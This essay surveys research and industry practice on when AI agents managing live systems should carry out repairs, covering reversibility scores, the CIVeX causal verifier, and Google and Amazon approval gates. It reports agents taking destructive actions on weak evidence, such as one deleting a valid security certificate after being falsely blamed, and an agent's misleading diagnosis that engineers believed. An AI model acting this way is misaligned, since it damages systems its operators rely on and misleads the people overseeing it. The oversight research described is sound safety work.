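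Agents can also fix problems they have misdiagnosed. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 failures to diagnose and repair in running test systems. Depending on the agent and model, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one. The gap probably overstates how much a correct diagnosis helps, because some failures are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Some of the "wrong" diagnoses may also have been partly right, since the grader could fail an answer for missing details.

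The agent should therefore compare the threshold with the probability that its action will help. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its diagnosis, and its repair would work 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. The repair then has a 64% chance of working.

An agent that acts before it finds the cause of a failure can destroy the evidence it needs. Restarting a server, for example, clears memory that might have shown a leak, so the same failure may return and be no easier to explain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating a suspect component and recording its history before deleting it, to preserve the evidence. A harness could similarly save a copy of a server's memory and recent logs before each restart.

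An action that is usually harmless may occasionally do serious damage. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten, a restart does 1 unit of harm, but in the tenth it interrupts a job that other services depend on and does 100 units. The average harm is then 10.9 units, which raises the threshold for acting from 14% to 55%.

Other actions only seem reversible. In *AI in SRE*, a paper on how Google runs its live systems, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that returning to the last working version becomes risky when developers release many changes in quick succession, because undoing the faulty change may also remove security patches that came after it. They recommend switching off the faulty feature or releasing a targeted fix instead. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that restoring an old configuration does not undo what a program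 has already written to outside systems. For example, if a faulty payment service has charged customers twice, someone must also refund them.

### Scoring reach and reversibility

Two recent systems try to build these concerns into the decision. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested one called GuardedAct on five kinds of fault in a small social network application. A language model proposes repairs, and GuardedAct simulates each on a simplified copy of the system to estimate its reach, meaning how much of the other services' traffic it would disrupt. It combines this with a reversibility score r for that type of action:

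score = 1 − (reach / largest reach among the proposals) × (1 − r).

GuardedAct carries out actions that score at least 0.6 and passes the rest to a person. When the model's repairs ran without checks, they degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services. With GuardedAct, this fell to 5.2%, and the share of failures that ended within five minutes rose from 64% to 87.4%. The simulation added about eight seconds, and 35% of actions went to a person.

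Restarts have the lowest reversibility score, 0.10, because nobody can restore what was in memory. GuardedAct therefore carries out a restart only if its reach is less than about 44% of the largest reach among the proposed actions. Undoing a configuration change has a reversibility score of 0.90, so its total score is always at least 0.90 and it passes however many services it would disrupt. Google's warning suggests that this is too lenient. The score also doesn't measure whether the diagnosis is right, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct can carry out a harmless-looking action on the wrong service.

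*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also considers the chance of success. It compares restarting a database with clearing a cache, where each has a 70% chance of fixing the problem. A system that ranks actions by their chance of success would rank the two equally, although the restart would affect far more services and is much harder to undo. The paper's method rejects any action that exceeds a limit on reach, irreversibility or uncertainty, and can also wait for evidence, ask a person or do nothing.

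In tests on a train-booking application, a language model without these limits had a false-repair rate of 21.4%, counting repairs that failed or made things worse. The new method had a rate of 11.2% and passed 36.5% of decisions to a person. It slightly missed its 10% safety target, even in the kind of system it had trained on. An action's typical score can also be wrong for a particular system, as with the earlier "cache" that held the only copy of its data.

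### CIVeX: a causal certificate for each action

None of these scores depends on whether the evidence for an action is causal. In May 2026, Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, proposed a program that checks this before an agent's action takes effect. CIVeX does not choose actions or discover causes. Someone must supply a causal graph, and CIVeX then does the following:

1. It translates the proposed action into a causal question about the average outcome under do(action).
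2. It checks whether the graph makes the effect identifiable, using back-door or front-door adjustment.
3. If the effect is identifiable, CIVeX estimates it from past data and calculates a 95% lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate designed to exceed the true effect at most 5% of the time. If the bound is at least zero and the action's cost is within a set limit, the verdict is *execute*. Otherwise, it is *reject*.
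4. If the effect is not identifiable, the verdict is *experiment* when the action is reversible and cheap enough, and *abstain* when it isn't. After an experiment, the agent submits the action again with the new data.

An approved action comes with a causal certificate, which records the causal graph, the assumptions, the argument that the effect is identifiable, the estimate and its lower bound, a digital fingerprint of the data, and a limit on the possible harm. An auditor can use the certificate to repeat the decision later.

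In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table, which speeds up searches. Engineers tend to add indexes to busy tables, so query and write volumes affect both whether a table has an index and how much time the index saves. CIVeX adjusts for both volumes, which are in the data, and estimates that the index would save 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The cost is 0.05, below the limit of 0.5, so the verdict is *execute*. If the graph also contained a hidden common cause of indexing and speed, the verdict would be *experiment* or *abstain*.

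Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated decisions about indexes, restarts, data migrations, caches, logs and code branches. About half the proposed actions were harmful. With moderate confounding, adjusting for the recorded variables roughly recovered the true effect. With strong confounding, a hidden common cause usually made harmful actions look helpful and helpful ones look harmful. A false execution means carrying out an action whose true effect is harmful.

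An agent earns points equal to the size of the action's effect for a correct decision, loses that many for acting when it shouldn't, and loses 30% of that many for failing to act when it should. An agent that never acts still scores above zero because it earns points for refusing harmful actions.

| Method | False executions, moderate | Score, moderate | False executions, strong | Score, strong |
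|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the true effect | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Gate that trusts correlations | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Never acting | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

The Claude models received the same graph and a summary of the same data. Opus was nearly as safe as CIVeX, but under strong confounding it often abstained where CIVeX would have experimented. With moderate confounding, a simple gate that acted on correlations did as well as one given the true effect, while CIVeX missed many useful actions. CIVeX's extra caution is worthwhile only if strong confounding is common enough, and Rovai built the confounding into the simulations instead of measuring it in real systems.

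### How far the guarantee reaches

CIVeX is only as reliable as its graph. If the graph in the autoscaler example left out load, CIVeX would not adjust for it when an agent proposed removing the extra servers. From the 2,000 periods in the table, it would estimate that removal lowers the error rate by 22.5 percentage points, with a lower bound of 19.4. It would then certify the removal and return the verdict *execute*, even though removing the servers would raise the error rate from 25.25% to 30%.

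Rovai tested CIVeX with flawed graphs and again found no false executions. In these tests, CIVeX could no longer use some recorded common causes, but the graph marked each missing one as a hidden common cause. The verifier could therefore detect the confounding, and it correctly did not rely on the data. It is more dangerous to leave a common cause out of the graph because nobody thought of it. A sensitivity analysis could show how strong an omitted cause would need to be to change the conclusion, though automatic controls often create common causes that are strong enough.

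CIVeX also received ideal experimental data, in which the action had been assigned at random, at no cost or risk and without interference between cases. With strong confounding, CIVeX scored 0.99 without these experiments, exactly the same as never acting, so the experiments account for the entire gain. The result is good evidence for experimenting when the effect is not identifiable, but it does not show that the certificate can replace an experiment.

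Even with a correct graph, the guarantee only limits the probability that a proposal is both harmful and executed to 5%. The proof doesn't establish a limit on the share of *executed* actions that are harmful, though Rovai sometimes describes it that way. Suppose an agent makes 950 harmful proposals and 50 useful ones. A 5% error rate allows about 47 harmful executions. If CIVeX also approves all 50 useful actions, nearly half of everything it executes is harmful. False links among thousands of streams pose the same problem, and an agent that makes many poor proposals would need similar corrections.

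Rovai also tested CIVeX on records from an infant health programme, with simulated outcomes and all the common causes recorded. Always acting would have done harm in 487 of 7,470 cases, while CIVeX did harm in ten. In real logs from an online fashion shop, CIVeX made no false executions when deciding which products to recommend, while half of the products chosen by a naive method were bad choices. But CIVeX's accuracy of 56.2% equals the share of products that should have been refused, so it can't have approved any, and the result doesn't show that it can tell good actions from bad ones.

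The idea of limiting the probability of harm in advance is older. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced Seldonian algorithms, which keep the probability of some undesirable behaviour below a chosen limit. Strict versions tend to need too much data to be practical. Quasi-Seldonian algorithms need less, but keep the probability only approximately within the limit. CIVeX is closer to the quasi-Seldonian algorithms because the formula for its lower bound is exact only for very large samples.

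### What Google and Amazon require

Google lets its AI Operator agent act alone in minor incidents but requires a person's approval for critical operations. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, agents at first need approval for everything, and get more freedom for specific, well-defined tasks by matching repairs that human experts have verified.

The agent cannot change the live system directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate program, which does a dry run to predict the effects, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting changes. The program also accounts for current conditions, because diverting traffic from a group of servers may be safe at night and dangerous at peak times. If the risk looks high, the program sends the action to an engineer, even if the agent normally has permission to act alone. Engineers can pause all agents' actions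 at once with a "Red Button".

These controls mostly address how much damage an action could do, not whether the diagnosis is right. After acting, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears, and finishes if it does. This confirms that the incident is over, but not that the action ended it, because many incidents end for other reasons. The paper reports that AI-generated hypotheses helped engineers end incidents 10% faster, but gives no figure for how often the agent's own repairs were wrong.

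Amazon's Kiro team puts more emphasis on the diagnosis. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that must test and rule out competing explanations before it reaches a conclusion. By default, the agent can only read data, and 96.9% of its tool calls do only that. Each kind of action has its own rule, and only people may close incidents.

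In one case, an AI model's errors seemed to come from an overall shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two groups. That ruled out a general shortage and led the agent to a bug in how another system allocated capacity.

For difficult judgements, the Kiro agent consults models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agreement is less informative than disagreement. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict whether a patch would succeed before anyone had written it, all three agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

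Other operators explicitly require reversibility. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a computer security agent that may take only reversible actions on its own and must write a script to undo each one. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a network repair agent saves a device's configuration before changing it, and the system restores the old one automatically if conditions get worse.

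### Demanding evidence before a reversal

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a harness requires evidence. In each of 365 tasks, an agent's work was correct, but a message, file or misleading symptom then made that work look responsible for a later problem. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate, despite recognising that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections.

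The researchers tested three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four harnesses. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. This fell to 13.2% when a written rule required new evidence that the agent could check independently before it undid or deleted verified work. It fell to 11.9% when the harness blocked such actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed the request, and to 10.8% when the harness blocked them only if the conversation showed signs of an unjustified confession.

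Written instructions worked much better here than Kim and colleagues' general warnings about diagnostic mistakes, possibly because this rule sets a specific condition for a specific action.

The tasks favour the rule, however, because every accusation was false and the agent could never get the evidence to settle it. If an accusation were true and the agent still couldn't get the evidence, an agent following the rule would leave faulty work in place. Mao and colleagues did not test cases where reversing the work was justified. An agent that needs to undo a bad release quickly should therefore have to show less evidence than one that wants to delete a security certificate.

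### A new kind of incident

Some engineers doubt that rules like these will be enough. Boris Tane, who founded a company built on the idea, proposes that agents handle alerts first and call a person only when they are stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases, but predicts that an agent will one day face an incident too complex for it, try to fix it, and make it worse. People will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done, possibly while it is still making changes.

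This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't estimate how often it would happen. The mechanism is plausible, though, because automation meant to protect Microsoft's service made its November outage worse. The threshold formula doesn't account for this risk well, because companies estimate H from past incidents, and an agent may cause failures unlike any of them.

Google's approach could make the problem harder to handle. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that cannot keep up with the system's growth, and want engineers to design safeguards instead. But in Hochstein's scenario, the safeguards have failed and someone needs those skills. A company can reduce the danger by limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt and keeping a readable record of each. A failed repair is also evidence against the diagnosis, so the agent should need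 stronger evidence before its next attempt.

### Requirements for different actions

The evidence supports six requirements, which should be stricter for actions that are harder to reverse or could do more harm. In the earlier example of the broken cache at Anthropic, Claude proposed adding servers because requests and errors had risen together.

The agent should look for something that would differ depending on which rival explanation is true, such as the number of prompts from customers in the cache case.

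If the agent found the matching streams by searching through hundreds, it should correct for the size of the search, since some streams can match by chance. This correction would not have caught Claude's mistake, because the correlation was real.

**Mechanism.** The agent should point to a log line, a trace or a known dependency that explains how the cause produces the symptom.

**Predicted effect.** Before it acts, the agent should record how far it expects errors to fall, where, and how soon. In the earlier memory leak example, a recovery raised the probability of a leak only from 30% to 40%. Suppose the agent predicts recovery within two minutes, which has a 90% chance of happening if there is a leak and a 10% chance if there isn't. A recovery in that window would raise the probability from 30% to 79%.

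Suppose a change has the same benefit, harm and cost as the database failover, but the agent can first try it on 5% of traffic. If the trial reliably shows whether the change works, the possible harm falls from 100 to 5, and the threshold falls from 92% to (5 + 1) / (10 + 5) = 40%. The trial is less informative if the rest of the system absorbs the change's side effects.

The agent should state a **stop condition** before it acts, which is a result that would make it undo the change or call a person. The harness should enforce this condition so that the agent cannot reinterpret a bad result as a reason to continue.

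The table applies these requirements to three levels of risk. The middle threshold assumes H = 10 and c = 1.

| | Restart one of many servers | Undo a release or divert traffic | Fail over a database or delete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability needed | 14% | 55% | 92% |
| Rival explanations | Check for any that would make a restart harmful | Test the most likely ones | Rule out every serious one |
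| Chance | No test needed | Correct for the number of streams searched | Also confirm the link on new data |
| Mechanism | Not needed | A log line, trace or known dependency | Evidence for each step from cause to symptom |
| Predicted effect | Recovery of that server within minutes | Size, place and time | Also the effects on other services |
| Small trial | The restart is itself a trial | A few servers or a little traffic | A test copy of the system |
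| Stop condition | Stop after one failed restart | Undo automatically if errors rise | A tested recovery plan and a person's approval |

Some of these requirements are better supported than others. The case for correcting for chance and running trials follows from statistics, while that for stop conditions comes mainly from operators' practice. The exact levels are a matter of judgement, and a company should adjust them to its own record of failed repairs.

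An agent can write a plausible paragraph for every row, so the harness should verify as much as it can, including that the cited log lines exist, that the agent recorded its prediction before acting, and that the undo step works. A person's approval adds little if they see only the agent's explanation. The new engineers who believed Claude's account of the cache failure could have questioned it more easily if they had also seen the number of prompts.
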